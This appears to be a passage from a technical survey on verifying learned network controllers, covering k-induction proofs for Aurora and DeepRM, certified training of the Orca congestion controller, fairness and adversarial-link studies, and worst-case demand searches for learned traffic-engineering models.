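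The first property failed at every length. Each counterexample is a complete video of 12 to 36 seconds in which every chunk after the first arrives at the lowest quality. According to Eliyahu and colleagues, the inputs showed that the link could have carried more. The property does not guarantee spare capacity, because it counts a download as fast if it takes less than the chunk's four seconds of playing time. A 300 kbps chunk that takes 3.9 seconds meets that condition on a link of about 0.31 Mbps, where the lowest quality is the right choice. A better property would set a minimum throughput.

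The second property had no violation at any length checked. Kazak and colleagues had earlier found counterexamples to a stricter version, which requires the lowest quality immediately. They also found that Pensieve could fail to choose the highest quality for the last chunk of a video when the buffer was quite full and recent high-quality downloads had been fast. In 55 of the last-chunk counterexamples, it chose the lowest quality. Both checks covered single decisions, as did all of Verily's results, according to Eliyahu and colleagues.

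DeepRM decides which waiting job to start on a cluster of machines, or whether to wait. Eliyahu and colleagues checked whether it starts a job when there is room and waits when there is none. When the cluster was full, DeepRM failed to wait in some states, both with five small jobs in the queue and with five large ones.

Published results conflict on how the scheduler behaves when the cluster has free capacity. Eliyahu and colleagues define property 1 for a half-busy cluster with five small jobs and property 2 for an idle cluster with one large job. They report that only property 1 held, but their explanation of that result describes the idle cluster. Kazak and colleagues had found that the idle-cluster property held and the half-busy one failed, which suggests that Eliyahu and colleagues swapped the labels. But a later proof, described below, implies that the half-busy property holds, at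 least for the model checked there. The three papers may have used different trained versions of the scheduler.

### Proofs for runs of any length

Amir, Schapira and Katz extended the tool in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their version, whiRL 2.0, adds k-induction, which can prove a property for runs of any length. For liveness, the solver searches for x₁, …, xₖ such that

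T(xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁) holds for every i < k, and G(xᵢ) holds for no i.

The run may start in any state and need not form a loop. If there is no run of k states in a row with none of them good, then every k consecutive states of the system include at least one good state, however long it runs. If the solver finds such a run, the question stays open, because the real system may never reach the run's first state. whiRL 2.0 alternates this query with bounded model checking and raises k until one of them settles the question or time runs out.

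For the toy controller at a constant capacity of 10, a state is good if loss is below 40% and bad otherwise. A sender that starts at a rate of 50 passes through six bad states (50, 45, 39.5, 33.5, 26.8 and 19.5) before reaching a good one at 11.4. No run that starts at 50 or below has seven bad states in a row, so the query has no solution at k = 7, which proves the property for runs of any length. Without the limit of 50 on the starting rate, the query has a solution for every k, because a sender above 100 never recovers. Induction therefore needs a way to exclude states that the system cannot reach.

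Amir, Schapira and Katz used this method to prove that Aurora eventually slows down under heavy loss (property 4 above). The proof succeeded at k = 5 and took about four and a half hours. It also covers the cases that the search for loops misses, because it rules out any five bad decisions in a row, whether or not a state repeats.

Even so, the property constrains only the direction of the change. A sender could raise its rate by 2.5% four times, lower it by 0.25% once, and repeat. This would satisfy the property, but the rate would grow by about 10% every five decisions. Proving that the sender lowers its rate overall would require adding up the changes over the run.

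The other Aurora result conflicts with the earlier work. Amir, Schapira and Katz report a proof at k = 2 that Aurora eventually speeds up in excellent conditions, but Eliyahu and colleagues had reported a counterexample to the same property, also at k = 2. The two results cannot both hold for the same weights and transition relation, because the induction query searches for loops of two non-good states. The most likely explanation is that the models differ. The later paper describes Aurora with one hidden layer of 48 neurons, while the original has two, with 32 and 16 neurons. Amir, Schapira and Katz do not mention the conflict, so neither result can be assumed to hold for Aurora in general.

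For Pensieve, they proved a property about slow downloads at k = 1, in about 20 minutes. With k = 1 the query contains no transitions, so the proof checks one decision over a range of states. It covers runs of any length for as long as conditions stay in that range. But the range is narrow. The buffer holds exactly four seconds of video, and all eight past downloads took the same time, between 4 and 15 seconds in steps of 0.1. They also showed only that Pensieve does not choose the highest quality, which is weaker than the property Eliyahu and colleagues had tested.

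The DeepRM result came from abstraction, a technique that lets chosen inputs take any value. Amir, Schapira and Katz applied it to the inputs that describe how busy the cluster is. They proved that with five identical jobs in the queue, the model always scores "start job 2" above "wait". DeepRM therefore never waits in this situation, even when the cluster is completely full. The proof shows that the earlier counterexamples were typical behaviour rather than rare exceptions. After a failed check, it is therefore useful to run the solver on the opposite property.

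### Invariants

An invariant is a set of states that contains all the initial states and that no transition leaves. If it contains no bad state, the system never reaches one, and checking this requires looking only one transition ahead. For the toy controller at constant capacity, the rates up to 13 form an invariant, because the formulas for the next rate never give more than 13 when the current rate is at most 13.

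Checking a proposed invariant is fairly easy, but no algorithm can find a suitable one in every case. As a partial substitute, whiRL 2.0 lets the user choose an input or output to vary, then runs a binary search for the value at which a query switches from having a solution to having none. For example, it found a limit on how strongly Aurora can slow down in one decision in excellent conditions. A second search looked for the sending ratio above which Aurora always slows down.

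Amir, Schapira and Katz call these limits invariants, but neither search checks any transitions. The limits bound single decisions, and a further argument would have to show that a run stays within them. The second search is also coarse, since it stops once it has located the sending ratio to within 1. If the ratio is between 2 and 3, the loss could be anywhere from 50% to 67%.

The searches showed that similar training rewards are no reason to expect similar behaviour under heavy loss. Amir, Schapira and Katz trained several versions of Aurora on the same data until all of them earned similar rewards, and found that they failed in different ways. Some failed to slow down only when the highest sending ratio in the history was at least twice the lowest, so steady heavy loss did not trigger the failure. Others failed whenever the ratios rose above a certain level, even if the ratios were steady.

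### Reachable sets

Recent work on control systems often calculates which states a system can reach instead of searching for a violation. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes the basic procedure. The verifier starts from a set of states and computes a box that is certain to contain every possible next state, then repeats the step from that box. If no box contains a bad state, the system is safe for the number of steps computed.

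The weakness is that the boxes can grow even when the real set shrinks. On the toy link, rates between 11 and 12 lead to rates between 11.6 and 12.3, and the sender never leaves the range from 11 to 12.3 afterwards. Plain interval arithmetic treats the rate and the loss as independent, and gives these upper limits:

| Decision | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True highest rate | 12 | 12.3 | 11.9 | 12.0 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 11.8 |
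| Calculated limit | 12 | 13.4 | 15.8 | 20.6 | 33.9 | 75 | 202 |

After six decisions, the box includes rates above 100, where the controller would diverge, so the calculation can no longer prove anything. Better methods lose less precision at each step. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes analysing all the steps together instead, as whiRL does with its k copies, which gives tighter bounds but takes more computing time.

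*Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of automated drug dosing, treats this accumulation of error as a basic limit on such tools, which can cover only a fixed number of steps. It contrasts them with methods based on invariants, which have no such limit. Still, progress on runs of decisions has been slow. Only three entries in Marzari and colleagues' comparison of methods cover more than one step, and two of those give probabilistic guarantees. The third relies on a certificate, a function that plays the role of an invariant. When the certificate is itself a neural network, it must be verified too.

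In VerSAILLE, a method that *Vancomycert* also describes, an engineer first proves by hand, with a proof assistant, that any controller obeying certain rules keeps the system safe indefinitely. A neural network verifier then checks that the model obeys those rules in each individual decision. The published demonstration concerns aircraft collision avoidance.

The same division works for the toy link. Suppose a controller never raises its rate by more than 30% in one decision, and never raises it at all when loss is 15% or more. If the link's capacity is 10, loss is below 15% only when the rate is under 11.8, so a sender that starts at or below 10 never exceeds 11.8 × 1.3, or about 15.3, however long it runs. Both rules bound the output of a single decision, so a solver can check them without copying the model. The faulty controller breaks the second rule when loss is above 90%, while the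 repaired one satisfies both.

This approach needs a system description accurate enough to support the proof by hand. An aircraft follows known equations of motion, but an Internet sender shares its link with others whose number and behaviour it cannot observe. whiRL's transition relation would be too loose, since it lets almost any measurement follow any other. Both toy rules only restrain the sender, so they would also need a performance rule.

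## Can a learned congestion controller be proved to use a link well?

A controller can obey sensible rules in every decision and still leave a link half empty or crowd out another sender, because these outcomes also depend on the path and the other senders. Researchers have proved bounds on some of these outcomes for a few hand-written controllers. For learned controllers, a method called Canopy proves simpler properties of the model while training it.

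### What operators want

The table lists the usual requirements as quantities that a test or a proof can bound. The round-trip time is the time from sending a packet to receiving its acknowledgement, and the base round-trip time is its value when all queues are empty.

| Requirement | Measure | What it depends on besides the controller |
|---|---|---|
| High utilisation | Data delivered ÷ data the link could have carried | Capacity and how it varies |
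| Short queues | Round-trip time minus its base value | Buffer size, other senders |
| Low loss | Packets dropped per round trip | Buffer size, random loss |
| Fair sharing | Throughput of the slower sender ÷ throughput of the faster | The other senders' algorithms, delays and starting times |
| Quick recovery | Time to approach the new capacity after a change | Age of the latest measurements |

A property of the model alone cannot guarantee high utilisation because the same measurements can come from very different links. Suppose a sender transmits 10 megabytes per second and every acknowledgement arrives after the base delay of 100 ms. The link might have a capacity of 10 megabytes per second and be full, or a capacity of 1,000 megabytes per second and be 99% idle. The model receives the same inputs in both cases, so it produces the same output. The controller can distinguish the two links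 only by sending faster and measuring the effect.

Even that may not answer the question if the path adds jitter, which is delay not caused by queues. *Towards provably performant congestion control* (Agarwal, Arun and colleagues, 2024) describes two links on which one of the paper's controllers can measure identical delays and losses. The second link has twice the capacity of the first but no buffer. The controller then sends at the same average rate on both, so if it avoids overfilling the first link, it can use at most half of the second link's capacity.

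Measurements are also out of date when they arrive. On a path with a 200 ms round trip, a sender at 100 Mbps transmits another 2.5 megabytes before it can receive an acknowledgement that reflects a drop in capacity. No controller can avoid losses in that interval if the buffer is too small. A proof about utilisation, delay or loss must therefore include a model of the path.

### Proofs about hand-written controllers

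CCAC, a tool that Arun and colleagues introduced in 2021, checks a controller against such a path model. The model represents the whole route as one bottleneck link with capacity C, a buffer, a base round-trip time R and jitter of up to D seconds per packet. The link can also let a burst through without building a queue. The solver searches the allowed jitter patterns, without assuming how likely each one is, for a short run in which the controller breaks a requirement.

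The link's capacity stays constant within a run, but the solver can set the starting conditions. A run that starts with far too much data in transit represents a link whose capacity has just dropped.

BBR and Copa, two popular hand-written controllers, fail this check. Both estimate congestion partly from delay, so jitter can make them leave the link almost unused. Agarwal and colleagues therefore built CCmatic, a program that searches for controllers that pass. It proposes a simple rule, uses a solver to find a path on which the rule fails, discards every rule that would make the same choices on that path, and tries again.

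Under cc_qdel, one of the rules it found, the sender transmits at half its lower estimate of the capacity if a queue has certainly formed, and at twice that estimate otherwise. If R and D are both 40 ms, a round trip of 70 ms does not prove that a queue has formed, because jitter could account for the extra 30 ms. In a round trip of 90 ms, at least 10 ms must come from a queue. A link with a queue is busy, so sending faster until a queue is certain ensures that the link is well used, and then slowing down keeps the queue bounded.

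Agarwal and colleagues prove statements about short runs and join them by induction to cover runs of any length. They prove that the controller moves from each stage to the next. Its estimate of the capacity becomes consistent with the link, then narrows, and then the queue drains. They also prove that the controller stays in the final stage.

For cc_qdel, with D equal to R and a buffer of at least 3C(R + D), they prove that in steady state

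- utilisation is at least 89%;
- the round-trip time is at most 4.4(R + D);
- the sender loses at most three packets in any period of length R.

The delay bound is loose. With R and D at 40 ms, it permits a round-trip time of 352 ms, almost nine times the base value. Performance in the paper's tests was better than these worst-case bounds.

Small buffers are harder because when the buffer holds less than D seconds of traffic, a full queue looks the same as jitter, and the sender can learn that it has gone too fast only from a loss. Agarwal and colleagues prove that such a controller must either risk losses that grow with the link's capacity or take a long time to reach full speed. If it may lose at most f bytes in each attempt to speed up, and the buffer holds b seconds of traffic, its rate can rise by about f/b per round trip. With a 10 ms buffer and a limit of three lost packets of 1,500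 bytes each, the rate can rise by about 3.6 Mbps per round trip. Going from 10 to 100 Mbps then takes about 25 round trips, and reaching 1,000 Mbps from 10 takes about 275.

The theorem covers every deterministic controller that relies on its own measurements, so it also applies to a trained model that always gives the same output for the same history. More training cannot remove the trade-off. No such controller can provide both fast recovery and near-zero loss on such paths, so failing a check that requires both would not indicate a defect in the model.

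A second rule, cc_probe_slow, trades fast recovery for a limit of two lost packets per base round trip. The proof guarantees only 30% utilisation, and it uses a path model in which queues cannot be hidden, as they can be in CCAC's.

A third rule, cc_probe_drain, passed the solver's check only because the specification was too weak. Agarwal and colleagues had asked for a controller without large losses, but their formula allowed such losses while the sender was still narrowing its estimate of the capacity. cc_probe_drain periodically restarted that process, so in tests it lost many packets at regular intervals.

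All of these proofs concern a single sender with unlimited data to send. Agarwal and colleagues do not guarantee that their controllers share a link fairly, and in tests only some did.

### What stands in the way of a neural network

In principle, a solver could check a ReLU model against the same path, since both consist of linear constraints and either/or choices, but one obstacle is the size of the problem. CCmatic's rules have two to four cases, and finding the largest of them took 13 hours. Orca, the learned controller that adjusts CUBIC, has two hidden layers of 256 units. The longest runs in CCmatic's searches last 11 base round trips. If Orca made one decision per round trip, the solver would need 11 copies of its network, with 5,632 hidden units in total. The search for loops in Aurora took hours with far fewer units.

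Orca also includes arithmetic that is not linear. The congestion window is the amount of data a sender may have in transit, and Orca sets it to

window = 2²ᵃ × CUBIC's window,

where a is the model's output, between −1 and 1. The model can therefore cut CUBIC's window to a quarter or multiply it by four. The formula contains an exponential and a product of two variables, and CUBIC itself uses a cubic function. Agarwal and colleagues avoided such functions in their own rules because they slow the solver down.

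A third difficulty is repairing a controller after a proof fails. When a proof failed for one of CCmatic's rules, Agarwal and colleagues could change a line of the rule or reorder the stages. A neural network has no such lines to edit, so the usual remedy is to retrain it, with no guarantee that the proof will then succeed.

### How Canopy trains Orca

Yang and colleagues address this last difficulty by putting the verifier inside the training loop. Their method first appeared in December 2024 as C3, and the design and figures below come from that version. The later version, *Canopy*, keeps the central argument that a verifier's yes-or-no answer gives too little information to train on.

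They check two properties. The performance property has two parts:

- if queueing delay has been low in the last few time slices, the window must not shrink;
- if queueing delay has been high in those slices, the window must not grow.

Delay is scaled from 0 to 1, where low means at most 0.25 and high means at least 0.75. Under the robustness property, changing the measured delay by up to 5% must not change the window by more than 1%.

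At each decision during training, the verifier does the following:

1. It replaces the recent delays with a range, such as 0 to 0.25, and keeps all other inputs at their measured values.
2. It divides the range into five regions and pushes each through the model with interval arithmetic, as in the bound calculations described earlier.
3. It converts the output range into a range of window changes, using CUBIC's current window and the sender's previous one.
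4. If that whole range is acceptable, the region has a certificate. If not, the region gets a score between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the range that is acceptable.

For example, suppose the previous window was 100 packets, CUBIC proposes 120, and the model's output lies between −0.2 and 0.3. The new window then lies between about 91 and 182 packets, a change of −9 to +82. Under the low-delay rule, only the positive part of this 91-packet range is acceptable, so the score is 82/91, or 0.90, and there is no certificate.

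The training reward is 75% Orca's usual reward, which favours high throughput and low delay, and 25% the verifier's score. Training can therefore still favour a model with a worse verifier's score if its average performance is better.

The score doesn't distinguish between degrees of failure when a model is badly wrong, although Yang and colleagues describe it as a smooth measure of how close the model is to satisfying the property. A range from −10 to −5 and a range from −90 to −60 both score 0, so training gets no signal that the first is closer to acceptable. A score of 0.90 also doesn't mean that the model behaves correctly in 90% of states, because interval arithmetic can include outputs that the model never produces.

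### What the certificates cover

After training, Yang and colleagues ran the controllers on 18 artificial and 4 recorded patterns of changing capacity. At every decision, they divided the delay range into 50 regions and tried to prove the property for each one. The table gives the share of decisions for which all 50 proofs succeeded.

| Property | C3 | Original Orca |
|---|---|---|
| Low delay: window does not shrink | 62–71% | 1.8 to 6.5 times fewer |
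| High delay: window does not grow | 50–66% | 2.2 to 3.6 times fewer |
| Robustness to 5% delay error | 44–70% | under 5% |

Counting regions instead of whole decisions gives slightly higher figures, with 67–75% of regions proved for the low-delay rule and 54–69% for the high-delay rule.

This is a large improvement over Orca, but neither property is certified for every decision. Between a third and half of C3's decisions lack a full certificate for the high-delay rule. Some of these may still be safe, because interval bounds are loose and Yang and colleagues did not recheck the decisions with a complete solver. The certified shares are therefore lower bounds on how often C3 complies.

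The certificates are also narrower than "for all possible inputs", the phrase Yang and colleagues use to define them. Each one covers a range of delays but fixes every other input at the value measured at that moment. A certificate for one decision therefore does not cover the next decision, or the same delays combined with a different throughput or loss rate.

Fixing the other inputs also means that some of the failures and successes the verifier reports concern states that cannot occur. One of the fixed inputs is the smoothed round-trip time, which rises with queueing delay. When the queue is nearly empty, the verifier still tests the high-delay rule, so it combines high delays with a round-trip time that reflects almost no queueing.

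Even complete certification would not guarantee that Orca used its link well, because a sender that never changed its window would satisfy both parts of the performance property. Only Orca's usual reward encourages it to change the window in the right direction, and training on that reward does not guarantee that it will.

### Does certified training cost performance?

Yang and colleagues report that C3's 95th-percentile delay was 7–38% lower than Orca's with small buffers and 29–78% lower with large ones, at comparable utilisation.

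Outside measurements are less favourable to Canopy. Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *CCLab*, tested both controllers on recorded mobile links. Canopy used 91% of the capacity with an average queueing delay of 40 ms, while Orca used 83% with 29 ms. On links whose capacity varied at random, Canopy did worse on both counts, with 90% utilisation and 17 ms of delay against Orca's 96% and 13 ms.

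The two sets of results may concern different models, and the buffer sizes also differed. Yang and colleagues trained one model for each property, and Chen and colleagues describe Canopy as trained for robustness. Training for robustness adds nothing that favors short queues.

Chen and colleagues' results on artificial traces are hard to use for this comparison because they give Orca's normal utilisation as 81% in one experiment and 94% in another. The first experiment used 14 of the 18 traces. If the second used all 18, the other four would have to average 139% utilisation to explain the difference, which is impossible.

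### Sharing a link and adapting to change

None of Canopy's properties concerns other senders, but Orca has done worst in tests when sharing a link with them. In *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025) ran 6,270 flows over 404 hours on emulated links. They compared CUBIC and BBRv3 with three controllers based on reinforcement learning: Orca; Sage, which learned from recordings of existing controllers; and Astraea, whose reward includes fairness.

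Buffer sizes in the table are multiples of the bandwidth-delay product (BDP), the amount of data that fills the path without any queue.

| Situation | Learned controllers | CUBIC and BBRv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Two senders with the same controller, buffer of 1 BDP | One Orca sender gets more than twice the other's throughput; Sage is mostly fair, and so is Astraea within its training range | Both fair |
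| The same, buffer of 4 BDP | Orca improves | CUBIC less fair, BBRv3 substantially unfair |
| One sender against CUBIC, buffer of 0.2 BDP | Orca takes nearly everything | BBRv3 also dominates CUBIC |
| Four senders, buffer of 1 or 4 BDP | Sage and Astraea keep queues short; Orca's are the longest of the three | Both build long queues |
| Capacity and base delay change every 10 seconds | All three leave much of the link idle; Sage does worst | CUBIC does best, BBRv3 comes close |
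| Capacity and random loss change, with loss up to 5% | All three tolerate the loss | Both slow down drastically |

When several CUBIC senders joined a link with a shallow buffer, an Orca sender already using the link got up to about 100 times their average throughput. Orca builds on CUBIC, whose cautious increases and sharp cuts tend to even out the shares, so its developers had expected it to be fair. But Orca's learned model can override those cuts by up to a factor of four.

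Orca's behaviour also depends on which sender starts first. With a buffer of 1 BDP, an Orca sender that started before CUBIC took over the link, but one that started after CUBIC shared it fairly. The queue was never empty while the late starter was running, so it could not measure the base delay and sent more cautiously.

Astraea was trained for fairness, and it shared the link evenly at base delays of up to 140 ms, the limit of its training. At 200 ms, with four senders, the first sender took far more capacity than the others. Mazilu and colleagues could not reproduce the near-perfect sharing that Astraea's developers had reported. They suspect that the developers' test links used fair queueing, which makes the link itself divide capacity evenly and would explain part of the reported fairness.

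### Deliberately difficult links

The fixed scenarios in that study could miss each controller's weaknesses, so Chen and colleagues trained a second policy as an adversary. It varies the link's capacity between 1 and 96 Mbps to make a controller waste as much of it as possible. A limit on the average change per step stops the adversary from flipping between the extremes. It must also keep queueing delay above its normal level, so that the controller is not just trading utilisation for a shorter queue.

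The table gives each controller's utilisation on random traces and on the worst of six adversarial traces. Vegas, Illinois and LP are older hand-written controllers.

| Controller | Random traces | Worst adversarial trace | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy | 89.7% | 82.7% | 7 |
| Orca | 95.6% | 83.5% | 12 |
| Vegas | 65.2% | 48.4% | 17 |
| Illinois | 98.7% | 80.3% | 18 |
| CUBIC | 94.5% | 75.7% | 19 |
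| LP | 85.6% | 56.0% | 30 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learned controllers are more robust, but comparing them by the size of the drop exaggerates their advantage in some cases. Canopy loses the least partly because it starts lower, and it ends slightly below Orca. Illinois loses 18 points but still ends within about three points of both. LP's result is partly due to its design, which makes it give way to other traffic at the first sign of delay.

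The adversary did not always find the worst case. The trace it built against CUBIC reduced CUBIC's utilisation to 87%, but the trace it built against Vegas reduced CUBIC's utilisation to 76%. It may have missed other bad traces too, so the figures show only that utilisation can fall at least this far.

A second experiment corrupted one input, the lowest round-trip time seen so far. With errors of up to 5%, Orca's utilisation fell by less than one percentage point, although Yang and colleagues could certify its robustness in under 5% of decisions. The experiments altered different measurements, so their results do not contradict each other. They suggest that a model without a robustness certificate may still perform well on average under noise. However, the same errors raised Orca's 95th-percentile delay from 12.5 to 19 ms.

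### Do learned controllers fail more often?

How learned controllers compare with hand-written ones depends on which network condition changes. With one sender, a fixed base delay and varying capacity, the learned controllers in Chen and colleagues' tests lost less than the hand-written ones. In Mazilu and colleagues' tests, they also coped better with random loss, as Aurora's developers had hoped a learned controller would. When the base delay changed, all three learned controllers did worse than CUBIC and BBRv3. Fairness differed more among the learned controllers than between the learned and hand-written groups, although Orca was usually less fair than CUBIC.

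The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Chen and colleagues never varied the base delay or tested several senders together. Neither study estimates how often such conditions arise on real networks, so neither gives a failure rate for deployed controllers. Engineers can usually trace a hand-written controller's failure to its cause, which is a practical advantage over learned ones. For example, BBRv3 was unfair with large buffers because a second sender ended its start-up phase too early and so underestimated the link's capacity.

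### Which failures could a property check have caught?

Orca tends to shrink its window on an underused link. Checking the model would have caught this, because it directly breaks the low-delay rule. A robustness check could also detect a large reaction to a small measurement error.

Mazilu and colleagues also saw Orca fail to respond when capacity increased. An unchanged window satisfies Canopy's rule, so checking that rule would not reveal this failure. A stronger rule could require the window to grow by a minimum amount within a set number of decisions. Checking it would require several copies of the model, as with Aurora's liveness properties.

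The failure after a change in base delay is harder to catch. Orca judges congestion by comparing the current round-trip time with the lowest it has recorded. If a new route raises the base delay from 20 to 200 ms, the extra 180 ms looks like a queue even though the link is empty. A sensible rule about high delay would require the sender to slow down, so a model could pass a check of that rule and still leave the link idle. Finding this measurement error requires a path model in which the base delay can change.

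Fairness involves at least two senders, but comparing two of the controller's decisions might cover part of it. If two senders see the same delay and loss, the one with the higher throughput should raise its window by a smaller factor, or cut it by a larger one. Their shares would then move closer together, unless the adjustment was so strong that the slower sender ended up with the larger share. This property has the same form as the symbolic properties that Zangooei and colleagues check, so existing tools could handle the part that concerns the model.

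However, the rule would not cover Orca's dependence on starting order. A sender that starts late and has never seen an empty queue underestimates the queueing delay or misses it entirely. The two senders then estimate different delays for the same queue, so the rule no longer applies.

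## What has to be checked in learned routing and traffic engineering?

A company that runs its own wide-area network, unlike a sender on the Internet, knows the capacity of every link, so a check can compare a model's routing with the optimum. But the traffic is uncertain, because the model usually has to choose a routing before the traffic arrives.

### From traffic history to split ratios

A demand matrix is a table of how much traffic each site has to send to every other site. Each pair of sites has a list of fixed routes, called tunnels. A traffic-engineering model outputs split ratios, the fraction of each pair's traffic that goes down each tunnel. The usual aim is to keep maximum link utilisation low. This is the highest ratio of load to capacity on any link, and if it exceeds 100%, that link cannot carry all the traffic sent to it.

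*A Deep Learning Perspective on Network Routing* (Perry, Frujeri and colleagues, 2023) presents DOTE, a model that takes the 12 most recent demand matrices every few minutes and outputs the splits for the next interval. Training adjusts its weights to lower the utilisation those splits would have caused with the traffic that followed.

Perry and colleagues give an example in which the conventional method of optimising for a forecast overloads a link. Sites A and B both send traffic to D, either over their own direct links or through C, whose link to D they share. Every link has capacity 1. Half the time A sends 5/3 and B sends 5/6, and otherwise the amounts are reversed. The average forecast is 5/4 each, and the best plan for that forecast sends two-thirds of each site's traffic over its direct link. The busier site then sends 10/9 over its direct link, which exceeds the link's capacity.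 Sending 60% directly keeps every link within capacity in both cases, and DOTE learns this split.

*Teal* (2022) uses learning to speed up traffic-engineering optimisation. RedTE, which *NeuroRisk* (2026) cites, is a distributed system for traffic bursts shorter than a second. When several sites decide separately, a check has to cover their decisions together.

Models that choose next hops, the neighbours to which routers forward packets, have to be checked together for routing loops. Suppose routers A and B can each reach D directly or through the other, and each avoids its own direct link when the other's looks less busy. If both have outdated measurements, A may forward to B while B forwards to A, and packets will circulate between them, even though each decision is reasonable given its inputs. To find the loop, a solver needs a single query that includes both routers' models and allows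 their inputs to disagree.

### Guarantees from the design

With tunnels, most structural requirements hold whatever the model outputs.

| Requirement | Model that splits traffic over tunnels | Model that chooses next hops |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic reaches its destination | Guaranteed while a tunnel survives | Needs a check |
| No loops | Guaranteed if every listed tunnel is loop-free | Needs a check across routers |
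| Splits sum to one | Guaranteed by normalising the output | Guaranteed by the same step, if it splits traffic |
| Forbidden paths stay unused | Guaranteed by leaving them off the list | Blocking single links is easy; forbidden combinations of links need a check |
| No overloaded link | Needs a check, unless the system caps each tunnel's flow | Needs a check |
| Routing close to the optimum | Needs a check | Needs a check |

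The normalising step divides each tunnel's raw score by the sum of the scores for all tunnels between the same pair of sites. DOTE's raw scores are always positive, so the sum is never zero.

Perry and colleagues also describe versions of DOTE that maximise the traffic delivered. These versions cap the flow on each tunnel and, if the caps would overfill any link, divide all the caps by the same number so that they fit. No link can then carry more than its capacity, whatever the demand.

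That guarantee doesn't ensure good performance. Suppose two separate paths have capacities of 10 and 5, and the model outputs a raw cap of 9 for each. The second path would be at 180% of its capacity, so the system divides both caps by 1.8, which reduces them to 5. If the demand is 12, each path carries 5 and the remaining 2 units go undelivered, although the two paths together could carry 15.

### A robust split that wastes capacity

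Without caps, an even split of the same demand puts 6 units on each path, which brings the first to 60% utilization and the second to 120%. The best split is 8 and 4, which brings both to 80%. The maximum utilization under the even split is 1.5 times the optimum.

A model that always splits traffic evenly is perfectly robust to errors in measuring demand, because its output never changes. A model that always splits it two to one is equally robust, so a robustness check cannot distinguish the two, even though the two-to-one split is optimal here for every demand.

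Checking for overloaded links only partly shows how good a split is. The even split overloads the second path only when demand exceeds 10, so it passes a check that covers demands up to 10. Above 15, every split overloads a link, so even the best model fails the check. The ratio of maximum link utilization to the optimum is a better measure because, for the even split, it is 1.5 at every demand.

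### How close can any model get?

A model that has to choose a routing before seeing the traffic usually can't match an optimum calculated afterwards. In the example with sites A, B and D, suppose A sends 5/3 and B sends 5/6. An oracle that knew this in advance could send half of A's traffic and all of B's directly, which would put every link on the way to D at 83% utilization. The best split chosen in advance reaches 100% in both cases, 1.2 times the oracle's figure. A property that requires the busiest link's utilization to be at most 10% higher than under the best routing would therefore fail for every possible model on this network.

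An operator can allow for this by assuming a limit on how much the next demand can differ from recent ones. The limit must be realistic, since Perry and colleagues saw customer traffic on Microsoft's network exceed 100 times its average for long stretches. A proof that assumes demand at most doubles would not cover such a surge. Alternatively, the operator can compare the model with the best routing that anyone could have chosen without knowing the traffic, which is a fairer standard but harder to compute.

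### The search for the worst demand

Unlike a robustness query, a query about the optimality gap (how much worse the model's routing is than the best one) compares the model with the solution of another problem. Write h for the demand history, D for the next demand matrix, π(h) for the model's splits and U(R, D) for the maximum link utilisation when routing R carries D. The worst case is

the maximum, over all allowed h and D, of U(π(h), D) / (the minimum of U(R, D) over all routings R).

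Finding a bad traffic demand is a two-level problem. The outer level searches through candidate demands, and the inner level finds the best routing for each one.

For a learned model, the inner minimisation can be merged into the outer search. To show that the model breaks a limit of α, a solver only has to find h, D and some routing R such that

U(π(h), D) > (1 + α) · U(R, D).

R doesn't have to be optimal, because any routing that beats the model by this margin refutes the property. In the two-path example with α = 0.1, a demand of 12 and the split of 8 and 4 form a counterexample, since 120% is more than 1.1 × 80%. If no counterexample exists, the model is within 10% of the optimum over the whole range.

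The query is still much harder than a robustness check. The load on a link is the sum of demands multiplied by splits, so when both are unknown, the constraints contain products of variables. There are also many inputs. DOTE's history contains 12 × 110 = 1,320 demands between different sites on Abilene, a research network with 11 sites, and over 460,000 on Cogentco, a topology with 197 sites. Aurora and Pensieve are easy to verify because they have few inputs. Routing lacks that advantage, even though DOTE has only five layers of 128 units.

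If the history is fixed, the splits are constants and the products disappear. Solving one linear program per link then gives the exact worst ratio for that history over every possible next demand. For the even split on two paths, this ratio is 1.5.

Bound propagation could extend this to a range of histories. Suppose it shows that the second path's share always lies between 0.30 and 0.36, so the first path's share is at most 0.70. For a demand d, utilization is then at most 0.072d on the second path and 0.070d on the first, while the optimum is d/15, or about 0.067d. The model is therefore within 8% of the optimum for every history in the range. On a real network the bounds might be too loose to prove anything useful, but any ratio they did prove would be sound.

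### Finding bad cases for hand-written methods

The two-level search began with hand-written heuristics, which give up some solution quality for speed. In *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization*, Namyar, Arzani and colleagues (2023) built MetaOpt, a tool that searches for the input on which a heuristic falls furthest short of the optimum. They tested it on two traffic-engineering heuristics. Demand pinning, which Microsoft used in production, sends every small demand down its shortest path and optimises the rest. POP divides the demands at random into groups, gives each group an equal share of every link's capacity, and optimises each group separately.

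In their small example of demand pinning, a demand of 50 takes a two-link shortest path and leaves too little capacity for two demands of 100, each of which needs one of those links. The heuristic delivers 150 units. Optimal routing sends the small demand over a longer path and delivers all 250 units.

The two levels are harder to merge here because the heuristic itself solves an optimisation. The search looks for cases where the heuristic delivers little traffic, but the heuristic delivers as much as it can. If a solver could choose the heuristic's routing freely, it would pick one much worse than the heuristic's own and report a gap that never occurs. MetaOpt therefore adds constraints that force the heuristic's routing to be optimal for the problem the heuristic solves.

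One way to do this uses duality. For example, to send as much as possible of a demand d over a link of capacity 10, maximise f subject to f ≤ d and f ≤ 10. The dual problem is to minimise λd + 10μ, with λ + μ ≥ 1 and neither variable negative. The two problems have the same optimal value, so adding f = λd + 10μ to their combined constraints leaves only the best f. With d = 12, the right-hand side is never below 10, so a solver can't return a solution in which the heuristic sends only 4 units.

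The term λd is again a product of two unknowns. MetaOpt removes it by letting each demand take only a few values chosen in advance, such as zero, the pinning threshold and the maximum. For large networks, it also splits the sites into clusters and searches them separately. The gaps it found, as a share of the network's total link capacity, were:

| Network | Sites | Demand pinning | POP |
|---|---|---|---|
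| Cogentco | 197 | 33.9% | 20.8% |
| Uninett2010 | 74 | 28.4% | 20.2% |
| B4 | 12 | 13.2% | 17.9% |
| Abilene | 10 | 12.7% | 17.3% |
| SWAN | 8 | 2.3% | 22.1% |

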